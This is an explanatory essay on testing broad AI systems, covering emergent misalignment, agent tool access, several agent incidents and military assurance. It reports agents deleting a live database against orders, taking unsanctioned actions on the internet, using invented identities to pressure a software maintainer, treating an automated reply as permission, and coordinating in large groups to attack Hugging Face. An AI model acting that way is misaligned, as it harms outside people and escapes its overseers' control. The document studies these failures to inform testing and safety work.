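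The most informative part of the experiment was a control described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the model on nearly identical vulnerable code, this time presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The difference therefore lay in what the examples implied about the writer's intentions rather than in the code itself.

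*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that later researchers have found the effect in models of different families and sizes and with different fine-tuning methods, including ones that change very little of the network. How often the model misbehaves depends heavily on which questions the tester asks, so a single rate doesn't mean much.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* proposes an explanation. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Harmful examples from four unrelated fields all involved the same small set of patterns in these activations, and the patterns existed before fine-tuning. They seem to correspond to a badly behaved character, or persona, that the model could already imitate. On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more like a person who would write insecure code, and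 such a person also gives bad advice on other subjects.

The researchers tested this by interfering with the patterns. In their set-up, ordinary fine-tuning produced broad misalignment at a rate of 27.7%. Removing the patterns from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.0%. When they added the patterns to a model that had never had the harmful training, misalignment rose with the amount added, up to 45.4%. Removing the patterns from the training updates instead of the activations left the rate at 26.6%. Editing the model's weights after fine-tuning didn't eliminate the misalignment either.

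These results are strong evidence for a causal role, since the researchers could switch the effect on and off. They don't settle why the effects of narrow training spread in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes this question as contested and notes that different kinds of fine-tuning can produce different kinds of misbehaviour, which a single shared persona wouldn't obviously explain.

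After a developer updates one part of a program, testers often retest only that part and whatever depends on it. Emergent misalignment makes this shortcut less reliable. Waymo's school-bus fault showed that it can fail even in a car, but engineers could trace that fault through a few identifiable functions. A developer who improves a language model's coding has no comparable list of what else might change, and the model may no longer respond as it did before to questions in the equivalence class "unrelated to code". The same amount of bad data did more damage when the researchers divided it among several fields.

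Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning varies a lot from question to question. They could predict how well aligned a model's answers to a question would be after the fine-tuning by using its activations on that question before the fine-tuning. If this works reliably, a developer could use it to choose which questions to retest.

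### Predicting success one case at a time

The central idea of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is to forecast the result for each question separately. Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can fully verify a general-purpose system, because there is no single task or specification to verify it against. They also argue that an average score isn't enough to use such a system safely. They propose training a second system to predict, from the details of a case, whether the first will give a valid result, without having to predict the text itself. "Valid" can mean correct, safe or whatever else the user needs.

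They illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds 62.5% of the time. System A's results depend on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. The results of two others depend on both in a fairly simple way, and those of the last two follow no simple pattern. Their average scores give no reason to prefer one, but a passenger with a weather forecast can use system B much more safely than either of the last two.

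In an extreme case, system B always succeeds below a certain density of fog and always fails above it. Its operator can then cancel the 37.5% of trips with denser fog and complete the rest without a failure. If another system fails at random on 37.5% of trips, cancelling the same proportion leaves its failure rate unchanged. The predictor in effect defines the system's operational design domain one case at a time.

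A text-only model can decline a request or pass it to a person, which is the equivalent of cancelling a trip and is usually harmless. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a data science team that uses a language model to reformat messy data and accepts its work only where a predictor expects it to be right. This approach suits tasks where someone can check enough past answers to train the predictor. It suits a marketing speech less well, because the speech's effect on sales may take months to show and depends on many other factors.

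The predictor is also a learned system, and it may be wrong about cases unlike those in its training. Forecasts of rare behaviour have the same limitation. It is less damaging here because a predictor can reject anything unfamiliar, although it will then reject some requests that the model would have handled well.

### Whether breadth can make a system more reliable

A general model has learned from text about nearly everything, so it may cope with a case that a narrow system never encountered. This advantage counts against the opening claim about small goal sets. KataGo had no such background when it encountered rings of stones. Ganguli and colleagues found that general language models could act as simple recommendation systems with hardly any training for that job, and that larger models did it better. Burden and Hernández-Orallo's point about specialists with odd gaps also supports this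 view.

This is a good reason to expect fewer failures from a broad system, but its operator also needs to know where the remaining failures are. A narrow system that fails in 10% of cases, all of them in fog, may be safer to use than a general one that fails in only 1% of cases but with no pattern. Emergent misalignment also suggests that breadth can itself cause failures. A model copes with unfamiliar requests because what it learns in one area carries over to others, and in the same way, the effects of training on insecure code spread to unrelated requests.

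Developers can't easily limit a model to one job while keeping its broader abilities available for emergencies. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. Anyone who wanted to know what the game might write therefore had to test GPT-3 on more than fantasy role-playing.

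## Agents with general computer tools

AI Dungeon's players could get GPT-3 to write about anything, but the game could only display the text. A language model becomes an agent when a developer adds a program that reads the model's text, carries out the instructions in it and returns the results to the model.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe these agents as running in a loop. The model plans how to make progress, the program acts, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next round. They call the program that runs the loop the harness, and the software that connects the model to particular tools and services the scaffold. They note that self-driving cars and chess engines also run in loops, so the loop alone doesn't make an agent hard to anticipate. A chess engine chooses from only a few dozen legal moves each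 turn.

An agent can have fewer tools than ACAS Xu has advisories and still have far more possible actions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model had two tools, one that ran commands on a Linux computer and one that submitted an answer. The command tool accepts any text, so a command of 33 tokens could be any of the 6 × 10¹⁷⁰ passages counted in the previous section. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but some install software, search a disk or send a message to a stranger. The model could write the same text without the tool, but the tool runs it as a command.

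### The tools developers have published

Stein's study of 177,436 tools shows how quickly developers have been giving agents this kind of reach. The tools all use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and developers publish them in packages known as servers. Stein identifies five attributes of tools that widen the action space:

| Attribute | What widens the action space | What Stein measured |
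|---|---|---|
| Direct impact | Changing things instead of only reading or analysing data | Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads |
| Generality | Reaching any website or program instead of one service | General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads |
| Task domain | More kinds of work, and work with higher stakes | Servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 |
| Geography | Use in more countries | About half of downloads were in the United States |
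| Authorship | AI coding agents helping to write new tools | AI-assisted servers rose from 6% to 62% of new ones |

The figures for direct impact and generality run from November 2024 to February 2026, and those for payments and authorship start in January 2025.

Direct impact and generality matter most for anticipating what a single agent will do, while the stakes determine how serious a surprise would be. Geography and authorship don't obviously belong in this list. A calendar tool does the same things in any country, and it gives an agent no extra options if another agent wrote it. These two attributes matter more for how many agents are acting at once and how fast new tools appear. The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000 in thirteen months.

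Tools for particular programs drove most of the early growth in action tools, but tools that control a web browser or a whole computer later became the most downloaded. General-purpose tools make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads over the whole period, and 94% of general-purpose downloads included the ability to act. By contrast, 95% of downloaded perception tools, which only read data, worked only in a constrained environment such as a single service. The tools that could change something were therefore often the least restricted in where they could act.

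Download counts don't measure how often agents call a tool, however. A developer who installs a browser tool and forgets about it adds as much to the count as one whose agent uses it all day. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool in it. About 90% of the downloads were of software-development and other IT tools, so the figures describe programmers' agents much better than other people's. The rise in general-purpose tools is also less certain than the rise in action tools, because a language model classified the tools, and human reviewers agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool could act but only 72% on whether it was general-purpose.

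The 65% is best read as a measure of what developers make available to agents. However, in a survey that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

### An errand for a choir

Suppose the treasurer of an amateur choir gives an agent access to her email and her browser. She tells it that the choir seems to have paid for the church hall twice in March, and asks it to sort this out. The errand might go like this:

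1. The agent searches her email and finds two invoices for the same amount. A note at the bottom of one says that the hall handles refunds only through its website, so the agent now has a subgoal that she never mentioned.
2. It opens the website, where her browser is already signed in. The choir has two bookings at the same price, one for a rehearsal and one for the spring concert. Each has a "cancel" button.
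3. A help page says that customers must cancel a booking before they can claim a refund. Cancelling something is now a step towards the goal.
4. The agent can cancel either booking, write to the hall's manager, ask the treasurer what she meant, or ask her bank to reverse a payment, which might lead the hall to suspend the choir's account.

The agent can cancel a concert without a dedicated tool because it can use a browser to press any button on any page. Its reason to do so comes from a help page that somebody at the hall once wrote. A tester could have listed "click", "type" and "scroll" months earlier without learning anything about the concert. The agent had the same tools at all four steps, but changes in the environment kept changing what it could do with them.

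The treasurer can't safely predict the outcome from the goal either. "Sort this out" has several acceptable outcomes, including the agent finding that both payments were correct. If an agent has an independent 98% chance of choosing sensibly at each step, it has only a 45% chance of making 40 choices without a bad one. Many bad choices do no lasting harm, like most of the wrong advisories in the aircraft simulations, but if the agent cancels the hall booking and another group books the hall ten minutes later, the choir loses its concert.

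An outsider can also exploit the fact that an agent reads whatever it finds. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping an agent will follow them. But the choir's errand went wrong without an attacker, as real incidents often do.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live production database. The customer had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

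News reports of such incidents describe the damage but can rarely establish the cause. The agent might have been careless, had too much access or misunderstood the task, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, test the reported cause by rebuilding each incident offline in two versions. One contains the hazard that the report blames and the other doesn't, and the two are otherwise identical. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

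τ = Pr[harm | hazard present] − Pr[harm | hazard removed]

In their version of the Replit incident, the agent has to fix a bug in a demonstration program during a code freeze. The program's tests use the live database, and running them deletes its contents. Current models ran the tests and wiped the live data in about half of their sessions. In the control version, the tests used a temporary database, and all 15 sessions left the live data intact. A careful programmer would normally run the tests after fixing a bug, so a list of forbidden commands written beforehand might well have left out the command that runs them.

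Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents. Agents based on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of sessions without it. One of the incidents dates from September 2026, when Australia's government began investigating an OpenAI agent that had accessed government health portals. In the rebuilt version, the hazard was a browser with a saved sign-in. The agents entered a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of the 30 without it. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker.

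Wang and colleagues began with incidents that had already ended badly and put new agents in front of the same hazards, so these percentages don't measure how often agents go wrong at work. A rebuilt incident also can't show what happened inside Replit, because the researchers didn't have the company's logs. They had to correct 76 of the 253 original reports they collected, and a headline about an AI agent deleting a season of Swedish television turned out to describe a human error.

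The comparison between versions is much stronger evidence, because only the hazard differed. Another experiment suggests why the models made the mistakes. After each tool result, the researchers added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would delete the live database. This reduced harm for all five models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rate fell to 2%. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%. Repeating the rule against changes didn't help much either.

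So the models could usually avoid the mistake once they were given the relevant fact. But anyone able to write that warning already knows that the tests share a database with the live service, and could simply separate the two. Operators worry most about hazards that nobody has noticed, and nobody can write a warning about those.

### Out-of-scope actions in the AISI tests

An out-of-scope action is one the user or operator didn't authorise. Deleting the database was out of scope because the customer had forbidden any changes. In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported more alarming cases, in which agents given a cybersecurity exercise acted against real people and companies outside it.

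The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks that it uses to measure how well agents can hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

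Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

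The intervals use Wilson's method, which is standard for proportions, and assume that the runs were independent. The runs were not entirely independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the real uncertainty is larger than the last column shows. The 8% is also an average over seven quite different models, in a mix chosen by AISI.

Several unusual conditions made the behaviour possible. AISI had turned on internet access so that agents could download the tools a human attacker would use. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity in the public versions of the models. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions listed the simulated networks as in scope and several systems as out of scope, but didn't specify what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

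In some runs, the instructions mistakenly implied that the exercise could not be solved within its limits. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI also says it was previously unclear whether models with alignment training needed to be told not to deceive strangers.

A rate of this kind depends heavily on what the tester counts. A week before the incident, AISI had published figures for cheating in its cyber tests, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the goal. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The one run counted against it in July gives a rate of 3%, but that count covered only distinct actions on the live internet. Both figures are valid,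 but neither is the probability that GPT-5.6 Sol will do something unauthorised in an office.

### Simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

To study the behaviour without endangering anyone, Souly and colleagues at AISI recreated the situation in a simulation, using another language model to simulate the network, the websites and the people. They had a model write 100 scenarios in which several attempts at a hard cybersecurity exercise had already failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They ran each scenario five times, again with the cyber classifiers off.

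OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, although the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the agent had finished, so a longer test might have produced higher rates.

The researchers then took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope during early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." A human contractor would probably have considered this sentence redundant. Runs with the most serious behaviour fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The remaining rate was about 8%, with an interval of about 3% to 19%. These runs repeated only ten scenarios, so they carry less information than 49 independent trials would.

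Astra's reasoning did not reliably predict what it would do next. It often discussed whether a target was in scope, and sometimes attacked after concluding that it wasn't. In the same ten scenarios, it asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. This would have been a good fallback if someone had been there to answer, but the harness always sent the same automatic message, telling the model to go on to the next step using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this message as permission, sometimes after noting that it was automated.

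Souly and colleagues' main worry is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra correctly pointed out some errors in the simulated environment and sometimes used them to justify attacking. It also reported errors that weren't there, such as when it miscounted a 64-character code as having 63 characters. Souly and colleagues argue that the behaviour broke the instructions whether or not the environment was real. That is right, but it doesn't show how often Astra would attack something that showed no signs of being simulated. The July incident shows only that agents built on other models sometimes did.

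### Opposite results for the same two models

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI says that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI also reports that Astra was much less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office tasks.

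AISI's and OpenAI's results could easily both be accurate. AISI wrote its scenarios to provoke one kind of behaviour in conditions like those of the July incident, while OpenAI's tests covered other situations. A model can improve in most of the situations its developer trains and tests it on and still get worse in situations the developer didn't check. Similarly, KataGo learned to beat each known attack and then lost to a new one.

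An agent's failure rate over a thousand tasks depends on which tasks the tester chooses. This makes it hard to give a single figure for how far an agent can be trusted, comparable to Waymo's injuries per million miles.

Even when the field that an agent will work in is known, a suitable test may not exist yet. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, searched 1,304 papers on tests for agents to find a test that would suit a government office. It had to use realistic public-sector tasks, cover whole processes instead of isolated steps, and report figures for cost and fairness. No test met all of their criteria.

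### When the environment includes other agents

The best-known incident of the summer involved far more agents. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests in isolated environments in July 2026 when agents got out onto the internet and set up an unauthorised message board. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents using the board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which helped to attack Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data. The agents kept coordinating for days, and OpenAI said that they took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

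It isn't very surprising that an agent under test would break the rules, given the cheating rates AISI had measured. The cooperation was harder to foresee. Someone testing each agent alone could not have seen it, because each agent's environment included the other 1,199 agents on the board.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) attempted to reproduce the incident. Its agents contacted one another much more often after the researchers added a line to the standing instructions saying that the agents had been trained to collaborate with others when it helped. The researchers call this crude evidence that training agents to work in teams could also increase unwanted coordination. Attempts to cheat were nearly universal in the reproduction, so it may be a better guide to how such cooperation starts than to how common it is.

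In a smaller incident, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, set up exercises in which agents had to break into fictional targets, and told the models that they had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site. OpenAI's account suggests that the model mistook it for part of the exercise. If so, the model did roughly what Irregular had asked for, and Irregular failed to predict the result because it wrongly believed the model couldn't reach the internet.

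### What varied in these tests

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that people who call a system "more agentic" often mix up several changes. They describe an agent as a combination of four parts:

S = (M, H, E, U)

Here M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the person or institution that gives the agent its objective and authority. A developer can improve the model's choices, add tools to the harness or make the whole system easier to check, but none of these changes guarantees the others. The AISI incident combined capable models, open internet access, disabled filters, a very hard exercise and vague instructions, so we can't tell from that incident alone how much the breadth of the tools contributed.

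The controlled comparisons are more helpful. In the simulated tests, three OpenAI models faced the same kind of exercise with the same kind of tools, yet their rates of serious out-of-scope behaviour ranged from 0% to 29%. The size of the action space can't explain that range, so differences between the models must. But newer models differ from older ones in ability, training and apparently in how often they comment on being in a simulation, and the comparison doesn't show which of these matters. When Astra and its tools stayed the same, a single sentence about scope made a large difference. Wang and colleagues also kept the model and tools the same, and a hidden hazard in the environment raised the rate of harm from almost nothing to between a fifth and a third of sessions.

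Agents in the AISI tests had one assigned goal, finding a hidden piece of text, and a program could check whether they had found it. This goal was nearly as clear as winning a game of Go. All the variety in the agents' behavior came from the subgoals they formed along the way, so a short list of assigned goals is little help in predicting what an agent will do.

Still, the available tools determined which of those subgoals could do damage. An agent without internet access can't pressure a stranger who maintains open-source software, however determined it is to finish the exercise. Stein likewise says that the underlying model determines how likely an agent is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether the misbehaviour can turn into harmful action. On this view, the worst incidents require a large action space, but its size is a poor predictor of how often they will happen.

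The cleanest way to measure the effect of tools would be to change only the tools and keep the model, task and environment the same. Researchers have done something close to this for performance. Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a coding agent whose developers gave a language model commands designed for finding, editing and testing code. The developers showed that the choice of commands materially affected the agent's results even with the same model. But a change of tools could easily help an agent solve more coding problems while leading it to take more unauthorised actions, or the reverse.

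An experiment on unauthorised actions would also have to be fairly large. Suppose that replacing a browser with a few narrow tools halved the share of runs with such actions, from the 8% in AISI's incident to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550

runs with each set of tools, or about 1,100 in total. That is nine times as many as AISI ran in July, and no agent could be allowed to leave anything behind for the next one to find.

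## Military systems, from limited weapons to planning agents

Armed forces use some of the narrowest autonomous systems, such as warship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and are now buying some of the broadest, such as planning agents that can propose almost any use of a commander's forces. Militaries have formal procedures for testing what they buy, and comparing these systems shows which parts of those procedures stop working as systems get broader.

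### Limits on autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once a person has switched it on. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match for a stored target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. Its user therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

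The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A mine has only one possible action, and anyone who knows how it works can predict that it will explode when somebody steps on it, but not who that will be. The mine can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Despite this small action space, many states have banned anti-personnel mines because of their indiscriminate effects.

The laws of war require commanders to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. ICRC argues that this is possible only under strict constraints that "limit the number of potential outcomes". The main constraints appear in an earlier position paper, ICRC (2021), which notes that most armed forces already observe something like them:

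| Limit | Example | What the commander no longer has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only missiles, military radars and warships | Whether a lorry or building that the enemy was using at launch is still a lawful target |
| Duration | Autonomous mode for short periods | Anything that happens after the weapon switches off |
| Area | A gun fixed in one place | Who or what is outside its range |
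| Scale | A maximum number of strikes | The effects of further strikes |
| Situation | The high seas, far from shipping lanes | Which civilians might set the weapon off or be near its target |

The limit on targets narrows the weapon's goal set, and the limit on scale restricts how often it can act. The other limits make its environment smaller. The effects of duration and area multiply. Suppose a civilian lorry resembling a troop carrier enters each square kilometre of a region once every 100 hours on average. A weapon covering one square kilometre for half an hour has about a 0.5% chance of encountering such a lorry. A weapon covering 100 square kilometres for a day would encounter 24 on average.

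The ICRC also requires human supervision, with enough time to intervene and switch the weapon off. The commander still has to foresee as much, but the supervisor has a chance to step in if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

The ICRC would also ban two groups of weapons. The first is weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, such as one that keeps learning and changes its own targeting during use. The second is weapons that target people. The case against these is partly ethical, but it also concerns prediction. No list of sensor readings covers all the ways people surrender, or all the ways a soldier's condition may change after launch, such as when a lawful target is wounded before the weapon arrives.

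The environment stays unpredictable whatever limits are placed on a weapon. The ICRC acknowledges that some unpredictability is inherent in every autonomous weapon, and that circumstances can change between launch and strike. For example, a fishing boat can drift into a stretch of sea that was empty at launch. An enemy who works out the target profile might also trigger the weapon deliberately, much as KataGo's attackers exploited its blind spots. The limits make such surprises rarer but probably can't eliminate them.

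They also conflict with some of the reasons for wanting these weapons. Supporters want a drone that keeps attacking when the enemy has jammed its radio link, but nobody can call off a drone they can't contact. In 2026, the ICRC listed self-destruction and self-neutralisation as measures for cases where they are necessary. A weapon meant to keep an enemy out of an area for weeks can't have a short time limit. A state could accept the ICRC's reasoning about prediction and still decide that the military advantage is worth the extra risk.

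It is also unclear how predictable a weapon has to be. The ICRC gives no failure rate or test for "sufficiently" predictable, and it leaves states to work out exactly which weapons the bans it proposes would cover.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reported that some participants complained in early 2026 that the draft rules omitted agreed wording on predictability and reliability. The draft discussed in March proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The government experts working on the draft adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript.

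On 21 November 2026, the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument. It left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the treaty's members decide by consensus, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

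### Agents that advise commanders

The ICRC's 2026 paper doesn't cover computer tools that help people make decisions, even those that use AI. Such a tool can have far more possible outputs than a missile defence gun. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

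Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask whether anybody could keep a promise like that. Command and control is the work of directing forces, from setting a mission's aims to adjusting orders as it unfolds. They base their answer on the assurance case, a structured justification for trusting a system, which has three parts:

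- The claim states what has to be true for the system to be acceptable.
- The evidence is what testers have observed.
- The argument explains why evidence from the test supports the claim about the system in use.

For a robotaxi, the claim might be that it injures fewer people than human drivers do, the evidence might be 100 million miles of driving, and the argument would be that the next million miles will resemble those. Waymo's school-bus fault invalidated an argument of this kind because a software update had made the earlier miles a poor predictor of the later ones.

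Richard and colleagues think that agents mainly weaken the argument from test results to later behaviour. A military could therefore run every test its rules require, get good results and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

To find out where the argument breaks, they went through 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. They extracted 240 testing practices and worked out what each one takes for granted about the system. This produced eight assumptions in four groups:

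| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | 1. They can describe the relevant behaviour and divide it into equivalence classes. |
| | 2. They know what inputs the system will receive when they design the test. |
| | 3. The system's connections to tools and other systems stay fixed. |
| Stability | 4. Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process. |
| | 5. Results remain valid until somebody declares a change to the system. |
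| | 6. The system's objective stays the same. |
| Composability | 7. Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. |
| Supervisability | 8. A human operator understands the system and can step in before it does harm. |

Richard and colleagues say that agents weaken all eight. They mostly leave supervisability for later research, because assessing it requires studying operators as well as machines.

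### Two reassignments that look alike

Richard and colleagues illustrate the first assumption with a hypothetical agent that tracks the condition of military units and proposes moving them between tasks. One of its two proposals would transfer a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other would reassign the unit screening the main force (shielding it from the enemy) an hour before the main force goes into action, leaving that force exposed when it is most vulnerable.

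A tester who groups cases by type of action would put two unit reassignments in the same equivalence class and test only one. If the tester chose the maintenance unit's reassignment, the agent could pass and later strip the main force of its protection.

The tester could separate these two cases by dividing the class according to what each unit is doing and how soon the operation starts. But another day's plan might depend on a bridge that only the maintenance unit can repair, and moving that unit would then be the disastrous choice. The tester would have to divide the class again for that plan, and again for others. The system's documentation lists the units and data feeds, but nobody has a list of the reassignments the agent could construct from them, or of the effect each would have at a given hour.

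Even with a complete list of possible actions, a tester couldn't mark each one right or wrong without knowing the commander's plan, the time and what the enemy is doing. With 40 units and 10 tasks, for example, there are only 360 ways to move one unit to a different task, and a tester could read them all in an afternoon. The collision-avoidance table for small drones had 121 million states, but a program could judge every one of them because a near mid-air collision has an exact definition.

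Richard and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is "less a larger input space than weaker specifiability". A test needs cases that testers can group and an agreed way to judge the results, which software testers call an oracle. Go has a perfect oracle because the rules determine who has won, but KataGo's developers didn't know that rings of stones needed their own group. Testers of a military planner have neither reliable groups nor a reliable oracle. Observing real outcomes is a poor substitute because each battle happens only once, and a commander who rejects a plan never learns whether it would have worked.

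The size of the action space still matters somewhat, because each new kind of proposal has to be judged by its own standard. Someone also has to decide which reassignments the agent may make. Otherwise the agent can do whatever its tools allow, whether or not a commander intended it.

### Changing inputs, memories and objectives

The other assumptions fail for different reasons. In another invented scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group and chooses which sensors to consult. Suppose testers want to know whether fog makes the picture worse. If the agent consults different sensors in fog, the testers can't easily tell whether the fog or the choice of sensors caused a bad result. They can record where each piece of information came from and compare runs afterwards, but Richard and colleagues say this isn't enough to establish the cause.

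The third assumption, that connections are fixed, can fail without any technical fault. Several allies might link their national agents through a shared one. When another country joins, its agent has its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules. Even if the new agent works perfectly, the list of connected systems that testers certified and the record of which country is accountable for what are now out of date.

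Agents are hard to test with repeated trials because each step of an agent's work influences the next. Two headquarters can give the same planning agent the same information and get different plans, even if neither has made a mistake, so one good plan is weak evidence that the agent is good. The trials may also affect one another, as some did in AISI's July tests.

The naval agent also carries its memory from one watch to the next, so that an officer coming on duty gets an up-to-date picture. That memory mixes the agent's guesses with its observations, and the officer can't tell them apart. After a month, the agent may behave differently than it did when it passed its test. Testers normally repeat their tests when somebody installs a new version, but this change happens without one. The navy could freeze the agent's memory to keep the old results valid, but it would then lose the up-to-date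 picture that made the agent useful.

The sixth assumption fails when an agent changes its priorities during an operation. The agent might be responding to new intelligence, as its commander wants, or it might have misunderstood the commander's intent. Both can produce the same new list of priorities. A tester who judges the list against the original objective will penalise sensible changes, while one who accepts the agent's revised objective won't notice a misunderstanding. If units further down the chain of command then receive new tasks, the mistake spreads to them.

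Combining agents adds problems that testing each agent alone can miss. A supply plan, a strike plan and a reconnaissance plan may each be sound but be based on different locations for the same forces. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe results 43% of the time from a pair of models, but less than 3% of the time from either model alone.

Richard and colleagues' main conclusions are inferences from documents. They worked out what the testing methods assume and reasoned about how agents would violate those assumptions, but they didn't test a military agent. They used only public documents, so classified programmes may already deal with some of these problems, and they couldn't rule that out from a dozen interviews with people they knew. The argument about grouping cases has good support from outside the military. In the reconstructed Replit incident, for instance,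 running a program's tests was either routine or destructive, depending on which database they used. There is less evidence about objectives. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which agents drifted away from their assigned goals, but these don't show how often this would happen in a headquarters.

### Narrower claims that tests could support

Richard and colleagues don't think current methods can justify a broad claim about how a whole system will behave, but they think testers could support several narrower claims if the methods for doing so mature.

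A military could approve an agent for one role under stated conditions, such as advising on supply routes in a particular region. Richard and colleagues call this a bounded mission envelope. They borrow the idea from a self-driving car's operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is permitted to drive. Testers would sample cases from the stated conditions and report how much of that range they had covered. The approach is harder to apply in war than on the road because an enemy has every reason to create situations that the testers left out.

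Testers could also judge the agent's whole trajectory, because a final plan can look fine even if the agent used the wrong tool or did something irreversible along the way. Some requirements are easy to check from a log, such as a rule that the agent must find a replacement before it releases a screening unit. This check works even if the agent words its messages differently in every run.

Other requirements take judgement to check, and testers increasingly use a second language model as the judge. This is risky because, in studies that Richard and colleagues cite, the judges' verdicts changed when researchers reworded the scoring instructions without changing the meaning. Altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using these judges to explore and sort cases rather than to certify a system.

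Software can enforce some constraints by checking each action just before it takes effect. A rule might require a commander's approval for any change to the units protecting the main force within six hours of an operation. That would catch the dangerous reassignment even if no tester had thought of it. It wouldn't protect the maintenance unit needed at the bridge, because nobody had written a rule about that. Goals that commanders state in ordinary language are also usually too vague to turn into rules that software can check, so Richard and colleagues would use this method to enforce the boundaries of acceptable behaviour.

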